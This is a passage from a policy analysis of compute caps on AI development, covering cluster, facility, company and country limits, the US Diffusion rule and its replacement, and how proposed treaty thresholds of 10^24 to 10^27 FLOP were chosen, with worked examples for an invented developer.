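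Running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than a large training run, and separate copies don't have to exchange data. A government could therefore let companies buy as many chips as they liked to run models, while making it hard to combine those chips for training. Sastry and colleagues see this as a more targeted alternative to denying people chips altogether. It wouldn't affect video games, which don't need large numbers of linked chips, but it might affect other legitimate work that does, such as big scientific simulations.

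Aguirre would use a similar list of approved connections to limit both the size of clusters and the speed of running systems. He believes that current chips have the hardware for a first version. But Sastry and colleagues call this kind of hardware enforcement "highly speculative", and don't specify how slow the outside connections would have to be.

That choice has become harder as researchers have found ways to train with less communication. In the example above, the groups might combine their adjustments only once every 500 steps. They would then calculate for 5,000 seconds and wait for only 64. Even at one gigabit per second, they would be calculating about three-quarters of the time. The connection would have to be limited to around a tenth of a gigabit per second to keep them idle most of the time. A chatbot could still run over that connection, because text takes very little bandwidth,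 but developers might respond by compressing their data or combining results even less often. Combining results less often can make the training less effective.

The same methods weaken any cap that applies to one building at a time. The executive order's reporting rule covered a single data centre with connections of more than 100 gigabits per second between its machines. Fenwick's legal analysis, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, warns that developers might train frontier models across scattered hardware without triggering such a rule, and cites Google's DiPaCo, a distributed training method, as an example of progress towards this. Under a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s per building, ten linked buildings could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months instead of three years, if communication between them didn't slow the training. To prevent this, a cap would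 have to count all the chips that work on the same model, wherever they are, as the definition by Scher and colleagues does for unmonitored clusters.

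## Caps on the total compute of a company or country

If a cap applies to each building separately, a company that reaches it can open another building. A per-entity cap would count the chips in both, including any that only run finished models.

The simplest version limits the stock of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, under which nobody could own and use more than five NVIDIA H100s or 16 older A100s.

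A regulator could instead give each company or country a budget of FLOP for a month or a year. At full use, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a stock limit of 10,000 H100s and an annual budget of 3 × 10^26 FLOP allow the same amount of work. But under the budget, a company could own 100,000 H100s, use its annual allowance in five weeks and leave the chips idle for the rest of the year. If it then decided to break the rules, it would already have the hardware, whereas a company under the stock limit would first have to acquire more chips.

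How strict a share cap is depends on whether the total includes the holder's own chips. If no company may hold more than half of all AI compute, the largest company can have as much as everyone else combined. If the limit is half of what everyone else has, the company can have at most a third of all AI compute. The US government has written 50% limits of both kinds into its export rules.

A government could also issue tradable allowances. Suppose each allowance lets its owner run one H100-equivalent for a year, and a regulator gives two million to each of ten companies. Total compute can't exceed 20 million H100-equivalents, and a company with little use for its allowances can sell them to one that needs more. But a rich company could buy up six million. To limit the size of the largest holder, the regulator would also need to cap how many allowances one company may own. Sastry and colleagues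 list redistribution of AI development within and between countries among possible compute policies, but disagree among themselves about which of the listed policies would be desirable.

### The Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the United States adopted limits on how many AI chips most other countries could import. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, including chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

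Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally keep importing chips into those countries without a licence once they had certified how they would use them. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would refuse licences by default, much as before. The limits on quantity applied to all other countries, including India and Poland.

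BIS measured chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), the same measure that Scher and colleagues use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. For 2025 to 2027, each country had the same allocation regardless of size: 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Once a country had used this up, BIS would refuse further licences. BIS could double the allocation for a country whose government gave satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips.

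The allocation did not cover all the chips in a country. Exports counted only from 13 January 2025, and a chip stopped counting if it broke or left the country. Buyers could also use several other routes, each with its own limit:

| Route | Limit, in H100-equivalents | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 1,700 a year | Each buyer |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000, or up to 100,000 with government assurances | All buyers in a country together |
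| "National" approval for a data-centre company | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Each company in each country |
| "Universal" approval for a company from the US or a listed ally | 7% of the company's own compute | Each company in each country outside the US and listed allies |

Chips held by a company with national approval did not count against the country's ordinary allocation. Three such companies in Brazil could have had 960,000 H100s between them in 2027, about 19 times the ordinary allocation of 50,000, and a single company with approval in five countries could have had 1.6 million. The rule therefore capped what one company could hold in one country, not the total for a country or a company. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, accordingly describes the 50,000 as a cap on companies without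 special approval.

Small orders that needed no licence would also have added to a country's total without using up its allocation, because BIS planned to track allocations by adding up the chips it had licensed. Thirty firms could have imported another 51,000 H100s a year this way.

Companies with universal approval could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place at most 25% of their compute outside the United States and the 18 allied countries, with at most 7% in any one of these other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 there, and could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

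These caps were shares of the company's own total compute, so they did not limit how large that total could become. A company at its 7% limit in Malaysia could add another chip there by installing about 13 elsewhere.

The rule also controlled finished models, because a country that could copy the best models would have less need of chips to train its own. BIS required a licence to export the parameters of closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) if their training had used 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. The rule put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a country that had used up its chip allocation could still have paid to use a model running in the United States.

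### How BIS justified the numbers

BIS based the limits for nationally approved companies on an analysis of the clusters that developers would need to train the largest models over the next three years. It set each limit at roughly the cluster size it expected to be 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier, which is why the limit rose eightfold in about two years. BIS published the schedule in advance so that companies could plan, and intended to review the figures for later years annually.

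BIS justified the country allocation more loosely, as enough to let people develop any model short of the frontier. At half of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s take about seven weeks to perform 10^26 operations. BIS considered the parameters of a model trained with that much compute too sensitive to export freely. A country that pooled its whole ordinary allocation could therefore have trained such a model. In practice, many separate buyers would have shared those chips, and frontier models would have used more compute by 2027.

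The passage that sets the 7%, 25% and 50% limits contains no calculation, but the rule's general aims suggest their purpose. BIS thought American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. It also feared that every chip or model abroad was easier to steal or divert. The limits let the companies expand abroad while keeping most of their compute in places BIS trusted.

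BIS also wanted the low default allocations to push companies to apply for approval, which required strict security measures. The 50,000 figure is therefore partly a bargaining tool and should not be read as an estimate of how much compute a country can safely have.

### Repeal and replacement

Before the rule was published, many American technology companies warned that it would disrupt their business, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). They had reason to worry, since the rule capped sales to most countries. Foreign governments also objected. For example, the list of 18 allies left out Poland and Portugal, even though both belong to NATO and the European Union.

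Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. The decision came amid protests from industry and American allies and partners, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the allocations, so it is unknown how well they would have worked.

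The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Pillsbury, another law firm, said companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulation. Even with the rule unenforced, Chinese companies were not free to buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, because that restriction was older than the Diffusion rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in 2026 that the restriction still applied.

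In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on model parameters. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

The new rule also covers renting, to stop companies from getting round the restrictions on chip shipments by using computers in third countries (BIS 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is only about 760 H100s, and data centres that share work over a network count together. The figure is a threshold for needing a licence, and BIS can approve larger amounts. The government has thus gone back to asking where the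 chips are going and who will use them, without a fixed allocation for each country.

### Half of American shipments

The United States also adopted a share limit for sales to China, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From January 2026, BIS would review licence applications for chips like NVIDIA's H200 case by case, rather than presume refusal, if the exporter met several conditions. One condition limited total shipments of the product to China and Macau to 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.

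If NVIDIA had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau, which would be a third of the combined total. Under the Diffusion rule, the 50% limit applied to a company's total compute, so an American company with universal approval could have placed half of its compute abroad.

BIS wanted to ensure that computing capability in the destination country did not exceed that of the United States. The 50% limit does that for each product, and American customers can also buy newer chips. But it doesn't cap China's total compute, because it excludes chips that Chinese companies make themselves or rent abroad. The limit also depends on American purchases, so it stops rising once American customers stop buying the old chip and switch to a newer one, regardless of whether the danger has changed.

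### Balance of power guarantees

The American rules restrict other countries but don't limit how much the United States can build. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider agreements under which rival states would limit each other. They worry that a state with a small lead in AI could use its systems to develop better ones until others could never catch up. A rival that expected this might attack first, or take risks in its own AI development to keep up. The danger would remain even if everyone knew how to keep AI systems under control.

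A balance of power guarantee is a commitment meant to prevent any state from getting too far ahead. One form caps the inputs to AI development, such as the size of a model, the amount of training data or the total FLOP. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would let other states verify the cap, or would enforce it directly. Another form caps the total compute in a state's data centres. Aarne and Petrie think this cap would not need secure processors, because tracking chips from the factory onwards would be enough.

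Aarne and Petrie expect a cap on training inputs to slow the race without ending it, because algorithmic progress would continue. AI systems already seem to speed up the search for better methods, and a state with more chips could run more systems on that search. They think a cap on total compute would weaken some of this feedback by limiting how many systems a state can run at once.

Even then, equal amounts of compute might not mean equal power. Suppose two states are each allowed a million H100s. One triples what it gets from its chips every year, while the other doubles it. After three years, the first state's chips are 27 times as productive as they were at the start and the second's are eight times as productive, so the first state has more than three times the effective compute. If both had improved at the same rate, they would have stayed equal, but both would still have had much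 more powerful AI.

States could cap the measured capabilities of their AI systems instead. This would address secret improvements in methods more directly, but it would require tests that a determined government could not cheat, which Aarne and Petrie consider technically very difficult. Even under such a cap, a state with more chips could run more copies of an equally capable model and gain an economic or military advantage. Other options include sharing the leading models and giving each side a veto over the other's largest training runs.

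The hardest part may be agreeing on how much compute each state can have. An equal limit would require the leading state to give up chips or stop building while others caught up, while keeping current shares would require the other states to agree to stay behind. Aarne and Petrie admit that they are asking a lot of states that expect to win.

A leading state would much prefer to offer a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise not to build weapons that could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, and carry on developing AI. But by the time somebody invents a weapon the promise did not cover, a weaker state may be too far behind to bargain. It therefore has good reason to demand a limit on compute early, while it still has some leverage.

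### A budget that resets

To study how much a cap would slow the search for better methods, Barnett looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the total FLOP in each innovation's published experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many innovations would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

One cap Barnett considers is a FLOP budget for each researcher or company that resets at intervals, for example 10^21 FLOP per month. An authority could also renew the budget after an audit confirmed that nobody was using it for prohibited work. The example budget is very strict, since a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the hard cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take 83 years.

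A lot of important research would still fit within the budget. The experiments for the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 4% of one month's budget. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's central calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s.

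A cap on total FLOP and a cap on hardware would stop different research. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit of eight H100s would have prevented this work, while a FLOP budget would have allowed it.

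Barnett's calculation treats the cap as a single allowance for each innovation, so it doesn't account for a budget that resets. With a monthly budget, a team could spread a large project over half a year. Barnett also expects that researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. For both reasons, a budget's real effect could be smaller than estimated. On the other hand, the estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work testing whether a method works at larger scale. They also exclude innovations in post-training and methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

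Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute to develop, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled. If this continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress. But scarce compute could also push researchers towards the methods that would most undermine a cap, which are those that take little compute to develop and produce good models from little compute.

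By this estimate, the Diffusion rule would have done little to stop other countries from improving their methods. An ordinary allocation of 50,000 H100s is 50 times the hardware that the median innovation would need in 2028. Barnett likewise doubts that American export controls will slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough chips for it already. Governments would need very tight caps to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, probably combined with other measures such as laws.

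## Deciding whose compute it is, with one company tested under each cap

To apply a compute cap, a regulator needs rules for which operations or chips to count and whose total to count them toward. Different rules can make a total several times larger or smaller. The treaty drafts cover what to count in much more detail than whose total it belongs in.

### What to add up

The number format alone can make a fourfold difference to how many operations a cap allows. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti's 2023 draft, counts 32-bit operations and has no rule for other formats. If a court converted other formats in proportion to their number of bits, the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow 4 × 10^24 8-bit operations. Scher and colleagues' draft also sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but it counts each 8-bit operation as a whole one, so it would allow only 10^24 of them.

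Regulators also have to decide how far back to trace a model's history. Aguirre includes data preparation and any larger model that the new one learned to imitate, while Scher and colleagues count only training. They would exclude the compute a large model uses to write texts for a small one to learn from, because writing them changes no parameters. Miotti's treaty could be read either way.

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and spends another 10^23 having it write training texts, all in 16-bit arithmetic. The developer then trains a small model on those texts with 4 × 10^23 operations and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^22, both in 8-bit arithmetic. The table shows the small model's total under each method. It assumes that inspectors would add the two stages of training together, and that Aguirre, who gives no rule for number formats, would count every operation as one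 regardless of format.

| Counting method | Total for the small model, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| Aguirre | 1.35 × 10^24 |
| Miotti's treaty, small model only, converted to 32 bits | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Miotti's treaty, with the large model and its texts, converted to 32 bits | 5.6 × 10^23 |

If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposes, only his method would make the small model illegal. His method gives a better idea of where the model's abilities came from, but it requires records of every earlier model that contributed. Inspectors using the method of Scher and colleagues need to examine only the run they are approving, which is probably more practical when they come from a rival country.

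The narrower count leaves a gap, however. A developer could use an older model already above the cap, such as gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), to write the texts for a new model, and train the new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The new run would be within the cap, while Aguirre's method would give a total of at least 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap would not stop the run, though inspectors could still refuse to approve it.

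### Owner, tenant or host state

A per-run cap hardly depends on whose compute it is. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds a limit of 10^24 whether the developer owns the chips or rents them. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction". Miotti's treaty also puts the duties on states and doesn't distinguish between owners and renters.

A per-entity cap needs such a rule because some of the largest AI developers own very few chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips towards the cloud company that provides them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have almost none. But its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million.

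Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. Google rents many of its chips to other companies and uses others for work such as choosing advertisements.

If a cap applied only to owners, OpenAI could rent from several cloud companies and use far more compute than any one of them could legally own. If the cap applied only to users, a cloud company could own any number of chips as long as it rented enough of them out.

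It isn't always clear who the user is, either. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including those chips changes a developer's total by around 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The developer may be unable to switch the chips to research, which is a reason to leave them out, but it may still earn money from them. Until April 2026, Microsoft shared its revenue from running OpenAI's models with OpenAI. If a regulator had attributed compute to whoever earned money from it, OpenAI's total would have fallen when that arrangement ended, even if every chip had kept doing the same work.

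Leases can also move a lot of compute quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A regulator would need to decide how to treat short leases. A developer that rents a million chips for three months averages 250,000 over the year, but for those three months it can do everything that a company with a million chips can.

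Even legal ownership may be misleading. Data centre developers and outside investors own parts of some AI data centres through joint ventures or special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold a particular asset. Epoch AI generally ignores these arrangements and attributes the chips to the AI or technology company. If a regulator looked only at legal title, a company near its limit could easily evade the cap by putting each new site into a separate vehicle. Regulators would need to establish who controls each vehicle, much as they do for ownership limits in banking and broadcasting.

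To see how much these choices matter, take an invented developer, Alder, which uses 500,000 H100-equivalents at five equal sites:

- Alder owns one site in the United States, and a joint venture that it controls owns another.
- It rents two more American sites and one in Malaysia from a cloud company.
- The cloud company uses a further 100,000 H100-equivalents to run Alder's models for its own customers.
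- Alder's controlling investor also controls a robotics company that uses 200,000.

| What the regulator counts | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that Alder legally owns | 100,000 |
| Chips owned by Alder and companies it controls | 200,000 |
| Chips that Alder uses | 500,000 |
| Chips that Alder uses, plus those on which the cloud company runs its models | 600,000 |
| Chips used by all companies under the same controlling investor | 700,000 |

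Under a cap of 250,000, Alder would be comfortably legal by the first two counts and far over the limit by the others.

A cap on countries raises the same problem. If regulators count compute by location, 400,000 of the H100-equivalents that Alder uses count toward the United States' cap and 100,000 toward Malaysia's. If they count it by the user's headquarters, and Alder is American, all 500,000 count toward the United States' cap. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but this leaves out what they rent abroad. A cap on the chips inside China would leave it out too.

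Aguirre's plan combines several tests. The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs that might exceed the cap if the companies are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Read literally, the last test would add few companies, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Later, the custodian of the hardware would report how much computation the hardware had performed. For Alder's three rented sites, the custodian would presumably be the cloud company, so the agency would have to combine reports from different companies to learn Alder's total.

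Counting each chip towards both its owner and its user would prevent most of the evasion described here. The user decides what the chips compute during the lease, and the owner can take them back when it ends. The companies' shares of the world's compute would then add up to more than 100%, but this would do no harm if the regulator compared each company's total with a world total that counted every chip once.

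### One company under each cap

Suppose the regulator counts the 500,000 H100-equivalents that Alder uses, and that they run at 40% of their peak speed on average. In a year, they perform

500,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

If Alder used all of this for training, a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow about 6,200 maximum-size runs a year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to approve about 17 of these a day, and the approval process might limit Alder more than the cap does. A per-run cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow six runs a year, each taking about two months if the five sites could work together without delays.

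Each site has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about ten times the cap of 10^19 that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to *A Narrow Path*, assuming the cap applies to sites. Alder could comply by spreading the same chips over fifty sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, which would bring every site just under the limit. This would be expensive and might slow the largest training runs, but Alder could still perform roughly the same number of operations each year. If the regulator measured speed in 8-bit arithmetic, each site's peak speed would double and Alder would need a hundred sites.

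Under Aguirre's cap on running systems, a single system that used all five sites at 40% would run at about twice the limit. Alder could comply without moving any chips by dividing the work between separate systems.

A per-entity cap of 250,000 H100-equivalents would force Alder to give up half its compute, however many sites it used.

### Comparing Alder with the world

A share cap requires a figure for the world's total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", based on Epoch AI's data, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips would be different, because a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, while some 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2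 chips at a site in Indiana count as only 470,000.

Epoch AI also compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Scher and colleagues use 16-bit. This usually makes little difference to a count of H100-equivalents because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, most chips, like the H100, are roughly twice as fast in 8-bit. But converting the counts to FLOP/s requires the same format for Alder and the world. Using 16-bit speeds for Alder and 8-bit speeds for the world would make Alder's share look half as large as it is.

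Alder's 500,000 H100-equivalents are about 2.5% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Alder's share of the working chips would be 3.1% or 4.2%, respectively.

None of these figures would put Alder over a 10% cap, but the choice could decide whether OpenAI complied. Its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 8.6% of the chips sold and, assuming chips take three months to install, 10.9% of those in operation. The estimate has a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, so a regulator would need much better data before accusing OpenAI of breaking such a cap.

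The total also goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Epoch AI found that more than 60 large data centres represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (reported in Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That suggests a world total of around 44 million, though this is rough because some of those data centres were still under construction. If that total is about right, Alder could have doubled its compute since the end of 2025 and still have a smaller share than before.

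### What each cap misses

The next table applies three caps to Alder and two other invented cases. The per-entity cap counts the compute each company uses, and all chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| Case | Per-run cap, 10^24 FLOP | Per-facility cap, 10^19 FLOP/s | Per-entity cap, 250,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder at five sites, with every run below 10^24 FLOP | Within | Each site ten times over | Twice over |
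| Alder at fifty sites, with every run below 10^24 FLOP | Within | Just within | Twice over |
| A company with one site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, training one model for a month | Ten times over | Just within | Within |
| Five unrelated companies in one building, with 20,000 H100-equivalents each and every run below 10^24 FLOP | Within | Ten times over | Within |

Once Alder has moved to fifty sites, only the per-entity cap limits it. The company with a single site has a fiftieth of Alder's compute. A per-entity cap strict enough to stop its training run would make almost every serious AI company illegal, whereas a per-run cap limits the run directly.

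In the shared building, no company holds much compute or trains a large model. But if a government seized the building, it would have 100,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Only the per-facility cap would prevent a cluster that large.

Fifty unrelated companies, each with 10,000 H100-equivalents at a separate site, could together have as much compute as Alder and still comply with all three caps. If they pooled their chips to train a single model, the per-run cap would still apply to that model. The other two would apply only if the regulator treated the linked sites as one facility, or the cooperating companies as one entity.

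## How the numerical levels were chosen

The hard caps on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Running at half their peak speed, 64 H100s would take a year to reach the lowest cap, and 64,000 would take a year to reach the highest. A higher cap doesn't necessarily mean a less cautious author, since Miotti proposed 10^24 in 2023 and later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which has a cap of 10^27.

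Some of the gap comes from different goals for a cap, so two people who agreed about the dangers could still choose different numbers. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. Aguirre wants caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability law and safety regulation for less extreme systems. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent human-level AI that could badly disrupt society.

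The rest of the gap comes from how the numbers were chosen. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so every author had to reason from something easier to observe. The levels are all powers of ten, which suggests that the reasoning is coarse.

### Anchoring a cap to a known model

Miotti uses ChatGPT as the reference point for the 10^24 FLOP cap. This is imprecise because ChatGPT has run on several models, and by autumn 2023, when Miotti was writing, paying customers could use it with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that GPT-4 took a similar amount, so GPT-4 probably used 10 to 40 times the proposed cap. Miotti nonetheless cites GPT-4's exam results, such as a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, as evidence that AI was approaching human level.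 Those results could equally support a cap of 10^25 FLOP, slightly below GPT-4's probable training compute.

Scher and colleagues chose a level a little below the compute used to build DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B (3, 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP), which were near the frontier in 2025. One advantage of this choice is that many people have used these models without a catastrophe. That is decent evidence that a model built with 10^24 FLOP and the methods of the time is tolerable, though not that one built with 10^25 FLOP is intolerable.

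Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep using all three models, but it sets the cap below 5 × 10^24 because they expect data and methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. A new model at the cap would then be more capable than a 2025 model of the same size, perhaps much more. The lower cap leaves a margin for this, but a thin one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the fourfold gap between the cap and DeepSeek-R1 closes in about 15 months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so by that estimate a developer could have matched it within the cap by about April 2026.

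An anchor is also only as accurate as the estimate of the model's compute. Epoch AI labels its figure for Doubao-pro, a Chinese model, as high-precision because it could work from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. For Claude Opus 4, it had to guess from the likely size of earlier Claude models, which gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A treaty that set its cap "just below Claude Opus 4" might be off by a factor of four because of this uncertainty alone. Models whose developers publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data make much better anchors.

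### Starting above every existing model

Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system. He adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute.

A cap above the frontier is easier to adopt because no company has to withdraw a product or abandon a training run. But the number depends mostly on when it is chosen. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Applying Aguirre's rule a year earlier and rounding up to the next power of ten would have given a cap of 10^26.

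Choosing a level this way also involves forecasting when somebody will want to exceed the cap, since it has no effect until then. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On the fivefold trend, a run twice that size should have followed in about five months, so Aguirre's cap would have started to restrict developers around the end of 2025.

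By July 2026, no publicly known training run had reached 10^27, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so one may well have trained a larger model without disclosing it. Still, anyone who had supported a cap of 10^27 because they expected it to soon hold back the leading companies would have been wrong for at least half a year, while those companies kept releasing better models.

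### Comparing computers with the brain

Miotti also supports the cap of 10^24 with a 1998 paper by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated that machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. Miotti concludes that AI systems already use human-level amounts of computing power.

The cap limits total operations, but Moravec estimated the brain's speed, which he put at about 100 trillion instructions per second. Over the first 30 years of life, or roughly 10^9 seconds, the total is 10^23 operations, a tenth of Miotti's cap. Scientists disagree about which details of neurons matter, so it is hard to rule out that the brain is a thousand times faster, which would raise the total to 10^26. Neither figure includes evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, whereas a neural network usually starts from random numbers. Depending on these assumptions,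 the comparison could support any of the proposed caps.

Speed alone is a poor guide to ability. A single H100 performs nearly ten times as many operations per second as Moravec's figure for the brain, but it can't match a person's abilities. Miotti doesn't derive 10^24 from Moravec's work, and the passage is a more convincing argument for acting soon than for a particular level.

### Choosing whom to leave alone

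Another way to choose a cap is to decide who should be unaffected by it. Miotti argues that 10^24 FLOP is acceptable because the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in its data by 2024, up from 11 in 2020. Almost half of these models had downloadable weights, and most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have left most large open-weight models legal at that time.

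The draft starts requiring approval at 10^22 FLOP, a level that makes most sense as a way to spare hobbyists and small research groups. A hobbyist running two H100s at half speed would need nearly four months to reach it. Many academic experiments would also fall below it, but the European Commission's example of a small language model would not.

The number of people a cap affects will also rise as computing gets cheaper. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, performance that costs $1 million today would cost about $170,000 in five years, and a cap that once affected only large companies would begin to affect ordinary businesses. Aguirre expects a fixed limit to eventually cover small clusters or even individual chips.

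David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, raised a similar objection to a safety bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, which would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He expects the bill to cover much smaller AI startups eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also said the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge.

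This argument works well against a regulatory threshold, because paperwork costs a small company proportionally more. It works less well against a hard cap, which first restricts whoever has the largest runs. But the treaty drafts combine a cap with a much lower level at which duties begin, and Sacks's worry applies more strongly to that lower level than to Anthropic's bill. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a startup would need the consent of two governments for a run a thousandth the size of the one that concerns Sacks.

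### Levels that inspectors could enforce

A cheat has less hardware to hide when the cap is lower. For example, 64 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would cost about $2 million and fit in a few cabinets.

A government that wants a cap this low must therefore also look for small groups of chips, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for anything above 16 H100s. Someone who doubted that inspectors could find groups of 64 would have a reason to choose a higher cap, even if they thought 10^24 was the right number for safety. Inspectors could not enforce a cap of 10^22 against a secretive owner, since 16 unmonitored chips running at half speed can reach it in two weeks, so that level works only as a duty for people who have already declared their hardware.

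### The levels against the models of 2026

Anthropic has published some evidence of how much compute a frontier model needs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the models' compute, which is another reason not to base a treaty's limits on a closed model. Anthropic later clarified that the total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

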